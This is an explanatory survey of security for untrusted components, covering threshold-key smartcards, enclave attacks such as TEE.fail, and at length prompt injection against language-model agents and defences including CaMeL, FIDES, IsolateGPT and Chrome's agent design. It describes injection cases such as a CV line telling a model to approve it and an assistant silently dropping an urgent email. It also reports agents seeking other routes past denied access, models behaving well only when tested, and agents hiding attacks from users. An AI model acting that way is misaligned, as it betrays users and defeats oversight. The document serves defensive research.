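A company that buys finished chips cannot add circuits to them. Mavroudis and colleagues designed Myst for such a company when it needs to protect a secret key for decrypting messages or signing documents. Each of several chips holds a share of the key, and the key stays secret as long as at least one chip is uncompromised, even if nobody knows which one.

Suppose three chips each choose a random number from 0 to 99, and the key is the last two digits of the total. If they choose 41, 77 and 5, the total is 123 and the key is 23. An attacker with trojans in the first two chips knows 41 and 77, but the third number could be anything from 0 to 99, and so could the key.

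The chips can use the key without putting it together. Decryption involves multiplying a number from the message by the key. If that number is 7, each chip multiplies its own share by 7, and the computer that requested the decryption adds up the answers. Keeping only the last two digits gives:

| | Chip 1 | Chip 2 | Chip 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the key | 41 | 77 | 5 | 23 |
| Share multiplied by 7 | 87 | 39 | 35 | 61 |

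The result is 61, which 7 × 23 also gives. With numbers this small, anyone could work back from 87 to 41. Myst instead uses points on an elliptic curve, where nobody knows a practical way to reverse the multiplication.

A malicious chip could still cheat while the group is creating the key. Each chip announces a public number based on its share, and the numbers add up to the public key that people use to encrypt messages. A chip that waited for the others' numbers could choose its own to produce a public key whose private key the attacker already knew. Every chip therefore sends a digest of its number first and reveals the number only after receiving all the digests. The others then check that the number matches its digest.

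The prototype had 120 smartcards in 40 groups of three, and the cards in each group came from different manufacturers. A decryption took 119 milliseconds. Going from one card to ten added less than 1 per cent to the time, not counting the cost of the extra cards, because the cards work at the same time. The whole board performed 315 decryptions a second, and 120 cards working separately could have done roughly three times as many.

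Mavroudis and colleagues estimate security by assuming that chips are compromised independently. If each of three chips has a 10 per cent chance of containing a trojan, the chance that all three do is one in a thousand. The independence assumption may not hold. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, separate teams made the same mistakes more often than they would have if their errors were independent, and manufacturers may share a factory or a supplier. Myst's security also depends on the operator who chooses the chips and the people who write their software, because one programming error could affect every card.

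Myst needs only one honest chip to keep a key secret, whereas Byzantine agreement without signatures needs more than two thirds of the participants to be honest. Myst can rely on fewer honest chips because it does not have to keep working when one refuses to answer. Any chip in a group of three can therefore stop the group. A system can tolerate one refusal by letting any two of the three shares suffice, but then two malicious chips can recover the key.

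### When the program does not trust the host

Cloud customers have the reverse problem. They trust their own program, but it runs on the cloud company's machine and under the company's software. A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a processor feature meant to protect such a program from its host. The processor keeps the operating system out of the enclave's memory and encrypts the data it sends to the memory chips. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* page describes newer versions, including Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, that aim to protect whole virtual machines or graphics processors.

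A dishonest host could pretend to have an enclave, so the customer needs evidence before sending any data. Schneier explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that the enclave can produce a signed attestation that it ran the code the customer wanted. The signature depends on a secret key in the processor, and the host is not supposed to be able to obtain that key.

In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech announced that they had obtained such keys. Their attack, TEE.fail, uses a device that fits between a memory chip and its socket and records the encrypted traffic. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but The Hacker News (2025) reports that theirs cost less than $1,000. The researchers extracted keys from TDX and SEV-SNP machines, including, in some cases, attestation keys from fully updated machines.

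The attacker needs physical access and, according to Schneier, control of the operating system's kernel. Both are hard for an outsider to get, but a cloud company already has them, and it is one of the parties an enclave is supposed to keep out.

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) offers no fix, because AMD had already excluded physical attacks from what SEV-SNP protects against. An enclave can still protect data from an intruder who takes over the cloud company's software remotely, but the customer has to rely on the company's own security against employees who can open the servers.

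Attackers do not always need physical access to the hardware, because the enclave shares a processor with a host that may be hostile. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk describes CacheWarp (2023) as the first software-only attack to defeat SEV-SNP's protection against tampering. It also lists two attacks on TDX in 2024 and another attack, HyperTheft, that extracted an AI model's weights from patterns in encrypted data. In February 2025, Google found that AMD processors used a weak check on updates to their internal code, so a malicious update could run underneath SEV-SNP.

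Manufacturers can correct some of these flaws with updates, and customers use attestation to check that a machine has the updates. A stolen attestation key undermines that check. TEE.fail describes running work on a graphics processor outside its protection while still passing Nvidia's attestation. A dishonest host could therefore open up one server, steal its key, and use it to pass attestation for other machines that have no working enclave.

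## How does a language model differ from earlier untrusted components?

A network card, a browser plugin and the mail converter all run instructions written in advance, and the packets and attachments they handle are supposed to be only data. A language model receives both its task and its data as text.

### Instructions and data

Ordinary computers can also confuse instructions with data, because both are stored as numbers in the same memory. Suppose a program sets aside 16 bytes for a visitor's name and copies in whatever arrives without checking its length. An attacker sends 200 bytes. The first 16 fill the space and the rest overwrite the neighbouring memory, including the address where the processor should continue when the current function ends. If the attacker replaces that address with the location of the bytes just sent, the processor runs those bytes as a program.

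Modern processors have a no-execute bit for each page of memory, which the operating system uses to make a page writable or executable, but not both. The name goes into a writable page, so the processor won't run it. Attackers can no longer run their own instructions just by sending them, though they can still redirect a program to instructions it already contains.

Databases had a similar problem with SQL, the language that programs use to query them. A website might build a query by pasting a visitor's name between quotation marks. With a prepared statement, the database instead receives the query with a placeholder for the name, works out the query's structure, and only then receives the name.

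| What the visitor types | Pasted into the query | Supplied to a prepared statement |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | Finds Ann's orders | Finds Ann's orders |
| x' OR 'a'='a | Finds orders where the name is x or where a equals a, which means every order | Looks for a customer with this strange name and finds nobody |

Language models may never get a similar repair, though many developers expect one. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gave developers that warning in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In his example, a recruiter's system tells a model to score a CV against the job's requirements, then adds the CV. A candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. The model receives the recruiter's instruction and the CV as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token. No step in that calculation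 treats instructions differently from data.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, set out the calculation. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and the word "approve" starts as the same vector whether the recruiter or the candidate wrote it. The model then repeatedly updates the vector at each position by adding up contributions from the text so far:

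new vector = Σ<sub>recruiter's text</sub> *α*<sub>j</sub>*v*<sub>j</sub> + Σ<sub>CV</sub> *α*<sub>j</sub>*v*<sub>j</sub>

Here *v*<sub>j</sub> is the contribution from position *j* and *α*<sub>j</sub> is its weight. The next step receives only the total, which different contributions could have produced, just as 10 could come from 7 + 3 or 4 + 6.

A model can still learn to recognise where text came from, for instance from labels that the developer puts around the CV. Pant and colleagues calculate how reliable this can be. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, even the best test of a vector's origin is wrong in (1 − *d*)/2 of cases. The distance *d* is 1 if the two kinds of text never produce the same vector and 0 if they produce each vector equally often. If *d* is 0.98, the test is wrong in 1 per cent of cases, and an attacker can look for text that falls into that 1 per cent.

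Pant and colleagues conclude that nobody can guarantee perfect protection inside such a model. The starting vectors for instructions and data certainly overlap, because both use the same vocabulary. They assume that the later vectors, which reflect context, overlap too. Their proof therefore does not rule out a model whose later vectors keep instructions and data apart, though they also argue that finite training cannot certify this separation for every way of encoding a message.

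Experiments suggest that current models do not keep text from different sources apart. Chat models receive labels showing whether text comes from the user, a tool or the model's own reasoning. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained a classifier to detect how these labels affect a model's internal activity, using the same web text under every label. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening. With the correct labels, the classifier gave the model's reasoning an average 85 per cent probability of being reasoning. The average was 83 per cent without labels and 85 per cent when the whole conversation was labelled as user text. The label made almost no difference because the model was recognising its reasoning by its style. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2 per cent where the classifier measured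 the least confusion about the source to 70 per cent where it measured the most.

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) tries to build the missing separation between instructions and data into the model. It rotates the vector of every data token, so that "approve" in a CV starts as a different vector from "approve" in the recruiter's request. Models trained this way separated instructions from data better and resisted more injections, with no loss of performance. The rotation clearly marks where text came from, but its effect, unlike that of the no-execute bit, depends on what the model learned in training.

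David C suggests thinking of a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Tymshare could have repaired its compiler by passing a capability with each file, but a model has to work out what to do from the text it reads. He therefore advises developers to limit what a confused model can do, and not to use a model where the remaining risk is intolerable. He also passes on the rule that when a model reads something from another party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant that had just read a stranger's e-mail could then do only what the stranger could, which would be safe but rule out much of what people want from an assistant.

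OpenAI has also said that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). Even perfect separation of instructions from data would not stop every attack. A web page that gives the wrong bank details for a supplier contains no instruction, but an agent that relies on it may still pay the wrong account.

### Permissions for a changing task

As with the mail agent, permissions have to match the user's requests. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service that programmers use to track their work. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, and should have no other access to the user's account.

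Suppose the user then asks for a summary of the same issue. The agent no longer needs to write anything, so its permissions should shrink. But the conversation now includes the issue's text, some of which a stranger may have written, and software that uses the conversation to set new permissions will read that text too. Clearing the conversation first would be secure, but the agent would lose what it had learned.

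The issue may also say that it depends on another issue. A good summary might cover both, so the agent should probably open the second one. But if a comment tells the agent to open the company's salary records, the agent should not do so. Telling these cases apart requires knowing who wrote the instruction and how far it changes the task. Browsers can identify sources more easily, because a script usually comes from a stated web address over a secure connection, and a site's owner can list the addresses that scripts may come from. The address of a GitLab page does not show which of the page's sentences a colleague wrote. Signed documentation would help identify the author but, as with ActiveX, would not show that the author's instructions were safe.

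Somebody also has to translate the user's words into rules that a program can enforce. A reference monitor cannot enforce a rule against sharing sensitive data until someone defines "sensitive". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that existing systems typically leave this translation to a model and do not validate the result.

One way to keep strangers' text out of these decisions is to fix the agent's plan and permissions before it reads anything else. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, object that such an agent can fail if a software package is missing, and that nobody can list in advance every file an agent will need to find a bug. Published tests may hide this weakness, because only six of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, the most popular test of such defences, require the agent to change its plan or permissions.

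### Clicks, keystrokes and commands

A kernel can control access to files, and a browser can control access to cookies, because each receives requests that name these things. An agent that operates a web browser might issue only clicks and keystrokes. A click 400 pixels across and 300 down could close an advertisement or confirm a payment, so a policy based only on clicks can't allow one and forbid the other. A rule that allows or forbids the whole banking site is easy to enforce, but it can't allow some actions on the site and forbid others.

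*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a semantic gap between a policy about payments and a boundary that handles clicks. Ordinary systems have layers between a program's purpose and the hardware, so designers can put each check at the layer where a request has the meaning the check needs. An agent goes almost directly from a sentence to an action. One proposal creates a usable layer by checking the messages that the browser sends to websites, because making a payment produces a different message from closing an advertisement.

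### Labels that accumulate

Labels also accumulate in ordinary programs, but a checker can follow a program's variables to see which inputs affected a result. A language model's calculation combines everything in its input, so for now the only safe assumption is that each output carries the labels of all the inputs.

If an agent has read a payroll file and a stranger's e-mail, any sentence it then writes inherits the labels "payroll" and "untrusted", even if the sentence is based only on the office calendar. The agent may not send the sentence outside the company or use it to decide on a sensitive action. If the agent saves the sentence and reads it the next day, the labels spread to that day's work too.

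Researchers could try to measure how much each input contributed. One method is to remove the payroll file, run the model again and see whether its action changes. This gives evidence about one case, whereas a checker that analyzes a program can cover every path through it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also suggests estimating how much information about each input the output contains, or studying the model's internal workings closely enough to trace how information flows through it. Developers must also decide how finely to label the input. A web agent could label text by the site it came from, but a single page may contain text from many people.

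### A component that looks for another way

Kernels already have to withstand any system call from a hostile program, but somebody has to write the attack into that program. If the kernel denies the mail converter access to the address book, the converter will not look for another route on its own. An agent may look for one simply to finish its task, as OpenAI's agents did during internal tests in 2026. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore treats the model as a possible attacker of the trusted computing base, whether because of an injection, an error or a goal that its developers did not intend.

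Testing may not reveal such behaviour. Analysts use virtual machines to study malware, so malware often looks for signs of one, such as an unusually small hard drive, and does nothing harmful if it finds them. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model could likewise behave well whenever it recognised a test.

A model can also mislead the people who supervise it. A hijacked converter can return a false picture, but it cannot write a convincing explanation of why the picture is right. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people attacked agents built on 13 models. In 34 of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's reply to the user gave no sign of it. For example, a user asks an assistant to check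 for urgent e-mails. The assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read, leaves it out, and returns an otherwise normal summary. Contestants made 8,648 successful attacks in all. Users can often look at a log of the agent's actions, but it may be too long and complicated for them to notice anything wrong.

### The agent as an operating system

All these comparisons treat the model as a component inside a host. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues instead that the whole agent, including the software around the model, has become an operating system. The paper's three criteria for an operating system are that it shares the computer's files, processes and network among several activities, lets those activities reach these resources only through a fixed interface, and keeps information that affects later sessions. Coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's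 Codex CLI meet all three because they run several sub-agents at once, act through tool calls and save notes for later sessions, while a plain chatbot meets none.

Li and colleagues took 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and looked for each one in current agents. They judged 11 to be equivalent and 65 to be missing. Most of the missing mechanisms were protections, such as privilege levels, resource limits, and logs that the audited program cannot change. An agent runs the model's output with the same authority whether that output follows from the user's request or from a downloaded file. A sandbox around the whole agent limits the total damage but does not separate these two kinds of output.

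They then tested 25 of the mechanisms on three coding agents. Sixteen worked as their analysis had predicted, seven needed a more precise description, and two they had thought missing were partly present. Each tool ran its own access checks, so one tool could do what another had blocked, which violates complete mediation. Sub-agents inherited all of their parent's permissions. Rules written into the prompt met none of Anderson's three requirements for a reference monitor.

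The totals depend on how finely textbooks divide the subject, and a missing memory limit matters less than missing privilege levels. The comparison is more useful for deciding where to put protections. Li and colleagues treat the model as the agent's processor. It lacks a no-execute bit, so the software around it has to provide that protection.

### Can robust models carry the burden?

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that a monitor outside the model must check every action against an explicit policy. Training the model to resist manipulation is still worthwhile, but security should not depend on it alone. Developers can tighten an explicit policy without unexpected effects. If they remove a destination from an allowlist, the monitor still refuses everything it refused before. Retraining a model to refuse one more thing could make it accept something it used to refuse. Persistent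 attackers have also repeatedly got past defences that rely on a model's training or on filtering its input.

Williams-King and colleagues draw a similar lesson from memory errors in languages such as C. Decades of separate defences have not ended those errors, and they think the only lasting solutions are to use safer languages or to prove programs correct.

The opposing view puts more weight on the model. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says that most of the known attempts to steal information through ChatGPT fail because safety training makes the agent refuse. It compares injection to deceiving a customer-service worker, and expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist deception better than a person. The Decoder reports that OpenAI considers firm guarantees "challenging" but hopes to reduce the risk by continually finding attacks and hardening the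 model against them. However, OpenAI does not rely on the model alone. ChatGPT also checks whether an action would send information from the conversation to a third party and, if so, asks the user or blocks the action.

Success rates in the competition ranged from 0.5 per cent of attempts (on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5) to 8.5 per cent (on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro), so the choice of model made a 17-fold difference. Real attackers may succeed less often, because they usually cannot see the agent's conversation, as contestants could. But some attacks succeeded against every model, and more capable models were only slightly more robust, so progress in capability may not solve the problem. A rate of 0.5 per cent is also less reassuring when attempts are easy to repeat. If attempts were independent, 139 of them would give an attacker a better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

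The best recent evidence for model-level defence comes from *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo et al., 2026), which tested agents that work by typing commands. It compared Meta-SecAlign, versions of Meta's Llama models with extra training against injection, with two controls outside the model. One, Progent, allows only commands that fit the user's task. The other, based on a design called CaMeL, derives its permissions from the user's request and ignores anything the agent reads later.

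| Defence | Model | Attacks that succeeded without it | Attacks that succeeded with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign | Llama, 8 billion parameters | 25.8 per cent | 11.5 per cent |
| Meta-SecAlign | Llama, 70 billion parameters | 29.6 per cent | 7.8 per cent |
| Progent | GPT-4o-mini | 46.5 per cent | 43.0 per cent |
| Progent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5 per cent | 27.1 per cent |
| CaMeL-style control | GPT-4o-mini | 46.5 per cent | 43.0 per cent |
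| CaMeL-style control | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5 per cent | 9.2 per cent |

Neither of the outside controls produced a measurable improvement across the five models they were tried on, and Progent made Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly worse. Progent also cut the share of tasks GPT-4o-mini completed from 54 to 17 per cent.

These results do not show that outside controls fail in general. Nguyen and colleagues had to adapt both designs to agents that type free-form commands, and they limit their conclusion to those adaptations. The semantic gap is especially wide for such agents because a single command can do almost anything. The language model that judged each run may also have counted some blocked attempts as successful attacks, because its instructions were to count an agent as compromised if the agent's reasoning adopted the attacker's goal. Outside controls are meant to block the harmful action,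 not to change the reasoning. Meta-SecAlign faced attacks that Nguyen and colleagues had prepared in advance. Contestants in the competition could adapt their attacks, and they succeeded against a SecAlign model too.

Xiang and colleagues think some security decisions depend too much on context for fixed rules, so a model will have to make them, but under tight limits. The model might receive only a proposed change to the agent's permissions, in a fixed format, rather than a whole web page, and judge whether the change was reasonable. An attacker would have fewer ways to influence it, and developers could train it for one narrow job.

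Even a perfect model could not settle every case. Suppose an agent trying to fix an error finds a page that recommends installing a package. The package looks relevant but may be malicious, and people often follow such advice without checking it. Xiang and colleagues would leave some of these decisions to the user or to an organisation's rules, but users who are asked many such questions tend to stop reading them.

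## Which older designs have been rebuilt around language models?

Since 2023, developers who cannot make a language model reliable have tried building systems around it with designs borrowed from OpenSSH, information-flow control, browsers, containers and virtual machines.

### Two models with different privileges

OpenSSH's designers split their server so that the process reading strangers' messages had no special privileges. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes a similar split for assistants that read e-mail. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, and the designer assumes it could turn hostile at any moment. The controller, which is ordinary software, sits between the two models.

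The controller gives the privileged model names for pieces of untrusted text instead of the text itself. If the user asks for a summary of the latest e-mail, this happens:

1. The privileged model asks for the e-mail. The controller fetches it, stores it as VAR1 and tells the privileged model only that name.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller passes the e-mail's text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2.
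3. The privileged model tells the controller to show VAR2 to the user, and the controller fills in the summary.

An instruction hidden in the e-mail reaches only the quarantined model, which can write a false summary but can't send or delete anything. Willison allowed one exception to the rule about names. If the quarantined model chooses from a fixed list, such as "urgent" or "not urgent", the controller can check that the answer is on the list and pass it on, because such a short answer can't contain an instruction.

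Willison called his solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a developer who adds a feature can accidentally let untrusted text reach the privileged model. The user also reads the quarantined model's output, so an attacker can use that output to persuade the user to do something the assistant can't do itself.

### CaMeL

The pattern also allows an attacker to change a value in the plan without changing the plan itself. Suppose a user says, "Send Bob the document he asked for in his last mail", and the mail contains both the document's name and the address where Bob wants it. The quarantined model has to extract both. If an attacker has added text to the mail, for example in a message that Bob quotes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address. The privileged model never sees the address, so it sends the document there.

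Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed this out in 2025 and designed CaMeL to prevent it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. CaMeL keeps the two models, but the privileged one, the planner, writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. A special interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from. With Bob's document, the steps look like this:

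| Step | What carries it out | What the interpreter records or checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Turn the request into a program | The planner, which sees only the request | |
| 2. Fetch Bob's last mail | The interpreter, using the mail tool | The mail may contain untrusted text |
| 3. Find the document's name and the address | The quarantined model, which has no tools | Both values come from the mail |
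| 4. Fetch the document | The interpreter, using the file tool | Who may read the document |
| 5. Send it | The interpreter, using the mail tool | Whether the policy allows this address |

The policy might allow the agent to send mail only to trusted addresses. If Bob's address is on the user's list, the agent sends the document without asking the user. If the address is new, the interpreter can ask the user to approve it, as it would for the attacker's address.

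CaMeL is short for "capabilities for machine learning", but its capabilities are tags attached to data. They resemble Denning's labels more than Hardy's unforgeable references, because holding a tagged value does not give a program the right to do anything with it.

An attacker could also change the document's name but not the address. Bob's address would then pass the first check, and the host would need another rule to determine whether Bob may read that document. If he may, he would receive the wrong document even though both checks passed.

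Debenedetti and colleagues do not claim to have solved prompt injection. Somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and each question to the user adds to the approval fatigue that Anthropic described. Willison still finds such policies hard to think through after two decades in security, so he doubts that ordinary users will manage. But he considered CaMeL the first defence he had seen that claimed strong guarantees, and he liked that it did not rely on another model to spot attacks. The design also helps privacy, because the company that runs the planner sees only the request, and a smaller model on the user's own computer could read the mail.

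#### What CaMeL costs

The CaMeL paper claims to effectively solve AgentDojo, the test with 97 tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a rival system, reports a separate run of CaMeL's published code, adapted to fit the test. None of the 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of the 97 tasks without attacks, while SecureClaw and Progent completed 59 each. Progent let at least 20 attacks through. Progent did much better on AgentDojo than with agents that type free-form commands, probably because AgentDojo's agents choose from a fixed set of tools, which makes rules easier to write.

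An agent without defences completes more tasks but falls for many of the attacks. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) tested an ordinary agent based on GPT-4o. It completed 84 per cent of the tasks, averaged over AgentDojo's four groups, and 152 attacks succeeded. CaMeL's 30 per cent comes from a test with a different set-up, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much CaMeL reduces task completion.

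*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed half as many of AgentDojo's banking tasks with its policy checks on as with them off.

They also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. CaMeL sometimes updates a value's tag only if the program runs the instruction that changes the value, which is the mistake in the earlier salary example. CaMeL also retries after a refusal, using ordinary code that the interpreter does not track. Whether the policy refuses a program can reveal one bit about secret data, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest.

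*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) adapts the design to systems in which several agents work together, and includes a version of AgentDojo for testing them.

### Labels on a conversation

In CaMeL, the planner writes its program before any model reads the email. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, instead keeps the usual cycle in which a model calls a tool, reads the result and chooses the next action. It applies information-flow control to that cycle by labelling each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and recording who may see it. The conversation also has a label, which becomes untrusted once the model reads untrusted data.

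Under a simple policy, an agent may take an important action only while its conversation is trusted. An ordinary agent that has read a stranger's e-mail can then no longer send a message. FIDES avoids this by hiding a tool's result in a variable whenever reading it would change the conversation's label. The planner can look inside a variable, but only by accepting the new label. Costa and colleagues show what this allows with three requests about the user's latest e-mails:

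| Request | How FIDES handles it | What the planner learns from the e-mails |
|---|---|---|
| Send them to a colleague | Passes the variable to the messaging tool | Nothing |
| Summarise them and send the summary | Has a quarantined model write the summary into a second variable | Nothing |
| If one asks for a meeting, add it to my calendar | Has the quarantined model answer yes or no, then copy the meeting's details into a variable | One yes or no |

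The third request breaks the simple policy, because the planner has read an answer that depends on untrusted text. Costa and colleagues would relax the policy in such cases, since a yes-or-no answer is unlikely to carry an instruction. They left these restricted answers out of their tests because most of AgentDojo's tasks did not need them.

In the tests, they compared FIDES with the ordinary agent and with a stricter planner that could never look inside a variable. The completion figures are averages of the four groups of tasks:

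| Agent (using GPT-4o) | Attacks that succeeded, checks off | Tasks completed, checks off | Tasks completed, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 152 | 84 per cent | 42 per cent |
| Never looks inside variables | 0 | 47 per cent | 46 per cent |
| FIDES | 21 | 61 per cent | 50 per cent |

With the checks on, no attack succeeded against any of the three, after the researchers removed cases that AgentDojo had misjudged. The policy alone stops the attacks, so FIDES adds little to security here, but it lets the agent do more under that policy. The advantage of FIDES over the ordinary agent grew from 8 percentage points to 16 with o1, a later OpenAI model that handled variables better.

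These results depend on good labels. Costa and colleagues labeled a field untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it, but a company installing FIDES would have to guess where attackers might write. The researchers also tested only one kind of attack, though it was the most effective against GPT-4o on AgentDojo's leaderboard.

FIDES is supposed to refuse some of the tasks it left unfinished. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and a system that treats the file as untrusted should not make the payment. In another task, the user wanted a new password if there had been a suspicious payment. The planner could see the payment amounts but not the descriptions, which were hidden in variables. It guessed that a large payment was suspicious and changed the password. The policy allowed this because the planner had read nothing untrusted.

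### A language with the labels built in

Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for writing agents, to close the gaps they had found in CaMeL. Every value in LLMbda has a label, and every operation passes labels on. The conversation with the model gets the combined label of all the messages sent to it.

Two operations stop these labels from accumulating. One clears the conversation. The other, called fork, copies the conversation, runs part of the program in the copy and then restores the original. For example, a program can teach a model once how to find postcodes, then fork the conversation for each address. A hostile address could corrupt its own result but not the next one, because the fork discards everything the model read there. The result keeps its label when it leaves the fork.

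The interpreter is written in Lean, the proof assistant used for Keel. Garby and colleagues proved a theorem about every program the interpreter can run, including programs that a model writes during a run. Roughly, secret data cannot affect the probabilities of public results, except by affecting whether the program finishes. The same holds for untrusted data and trusted results. When developers need to treat untrusted data as trusted, they must write that exception explicitly into the program, where a reviewer can find it. The exception does not weaken the protection of secrets.

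The agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL completed without its policy checks, and two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. This is the best evidence so far that labels need not halve an agent's usefulness, but AgentDojo has only 16 banking tasks. The theorem covers how labels spread, not whether the developer chose the right labels or exceptions.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports even better figures for SEAgent, which monitors agents from outside the model. SEAgent builds a graph of which agents, tools and databases have passed information to each other. Fixed policies then block certain paths through the graph or require the user's approval. No attack in the tests succeeded, and agents completed about as many tasks as without protection. However, Ji and colleagues measured security on AgentDojo and a similar test,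 and usefulness on two other sets of tasks, so the results do not show how many of AgentDojo's own tasks an agent can finish under the policies that stopped AgentDojo's attacks.

### A process for each app

Some assistants let other companies add apps, such as one for booking flights. If all the apps share one conversation, each can read what the user told the others. A ride-booking app can also include an instruction telling the assistant to inflate a competitor's prices. Programs had the same problem before operating systems gave them separate memory.

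Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024), in *IsolateGPT*, put each app in its own process, with its own model and its own record of past conversations. Apps can communicate only through a central hub, which also receives the user's requests. If the user wants to e-mail a report from a cloud drive, the exchange goes like this:

1. The hub's model decides that the task needs the mail app and probably the drive app. The hub starts the mail app and, with the user's permission, gives it the information it needs.
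2. The mail app's model works out that it needs a file and asks the hub for help with that function. It does not learn which app will provide it.
3. The hub replies with the format that the request and the answer must have.
4. The mail app sends its request. The hub shows it to the user and passes it to the drive app if the user agrees.
5. The file comes back the same way, again with the user's consent.

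Ordinary software, not a model, carries the messages and discards any in the wrong format. Dates and numbers are easy to check this way, but free text can contain an instruction, so the user has to read it. To help, the hub compares each request with the plan it made at the start and warns the user if the request wasn't in it.

IsolateGPT aims to keep an attack on the mail app from spreading to the drive. It does not protect an app from the text it processes, so a malicious e-mail can still take over the mail app and misuse its capabilities. Similarly, Chrome's first sandbox contained a hijacked renderer but did not protect the pages inside it.

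Wu and colleagues found that IsolateGPT could do everything their unprotected system could, and that it added less than 30 per cent to the running time of about three quarters of requests. In tests by Ji and colleagues, IsolateGPT completed up to 34 per cent fewer tasks than an unprotected agent and raised false alarms in up to 20 per cent of tasks that needed several tools. Ji and colleagues are promoting a competing system, but their results may also be worse because their tasks required more cooperation between apps, which is where IsolateGPT interrupts most. They also showed that an attacker could influence IsolateGPT by planting text in a database it consults. IsolateGPT's warnings depend on a model's plan, so that model's inputs need protection too.

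### Browser rules for agents

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) adapts Chromium's Rule of 2, which allows code to have at most two of three dangerous properties. For an agent, the three properties are handling untrustworthy input, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and being able to change things or communicate with the outside world. An agent that needs all three in one session should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions.

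A mail assistant has all three if it reads mail from strangers, can search the mailbox and can send replies. A developer can remove any one of them:

| Property to remove | What the mail assistant may do |
|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | Read mail only from senders the user trusts |
| Private data | Work in a test environment without the real mailbox |
| Outside action | Send mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft |

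The rule is easy to remember and shows developers what they are giving up, but an agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. An attacker may get an agent with no private data to send spam. An agent that cannot act can still give its user false information, and one that reads only trusted text can damage an important system by mistake, as CrowdStrike's driver did. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover spam, mistakes, excessive privileges or misinformation, and recommends using it alongside least privilege. It also admits that a person may approve a harmful action without reading it.

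Chromium's properties are fairly stable, because a decoder written in C++ stays in C++ until somebody rewrites it, but an agent's properties can change with every message it reads. Meta suggests that an agent could browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens any internal system. The agent must not regain that ability during the session, because anything harmful it read on the web stays in its conversation.

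#### Chrome's agent

Google's Gemini can operate Chrome for the user. It has all three of Meta's properties, because it reads web pages, works in a browser where the user is logged in, and can click and type. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Google tries to limit the danger.

Site Isolation keeps each site's data in separate processes, but an agent that works on several sites could carry data from one to another. To limit this, Google uses Agent Origin Sets, which list the origins relevant to the current task. If a user wants to buy the ingredients for a recipe, the recipe site could be read-only, so that the agent can see it but not click or type there, while the shop would be read-writable. If the recipe page contained an advertisement from a third site, Chrome would not show it to the model. The agent could pass information from these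 sites only to the shop.

The first version of this design tracked only the read-writable set, so it limited where the agent could act but did not yet keep a separate list of what it could read. Parker explains that Google wanted to see how the limits affected people's tasks before adjusting them.

A second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks each action the agent proposes and rejects those that don't serve the user's goal. It receives a description of the action but no text from web pages, so a page cannot give it instructions directly. This resembles the narrow role that Xiang and colleagues had in mind for models that make security decisions. However, a hijacked planner still chooses what to propose, and may find a harmful action that looks like part of the task.

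Some of Chrome's checks follow fixed rules, while others depend on a model's judgement:

| Check | What makes the decision |
|---|---|
| Ask the user before opening certain banking or medical sites | A fixed list |
| Stop the agent from opening a web address it has made up, which might contain private data | A fixed rule that allows only known public addresses |
| Add a new site to the task | A variant of the Critic |
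| Allow a proposed action | The Critic |
| Look for injections on each page | A classifier, which is also a model |

The agent has no direct access to saved passwords, and Chrome asks the user before signing in to a site. Before making a purchase or sending a message, the agent "will try to pause" for permission, which is a weaker guarantee. The browser can enforce the agent's list of sites as strictly as it enforces Site Isolation, but a model decides which sites go on it.

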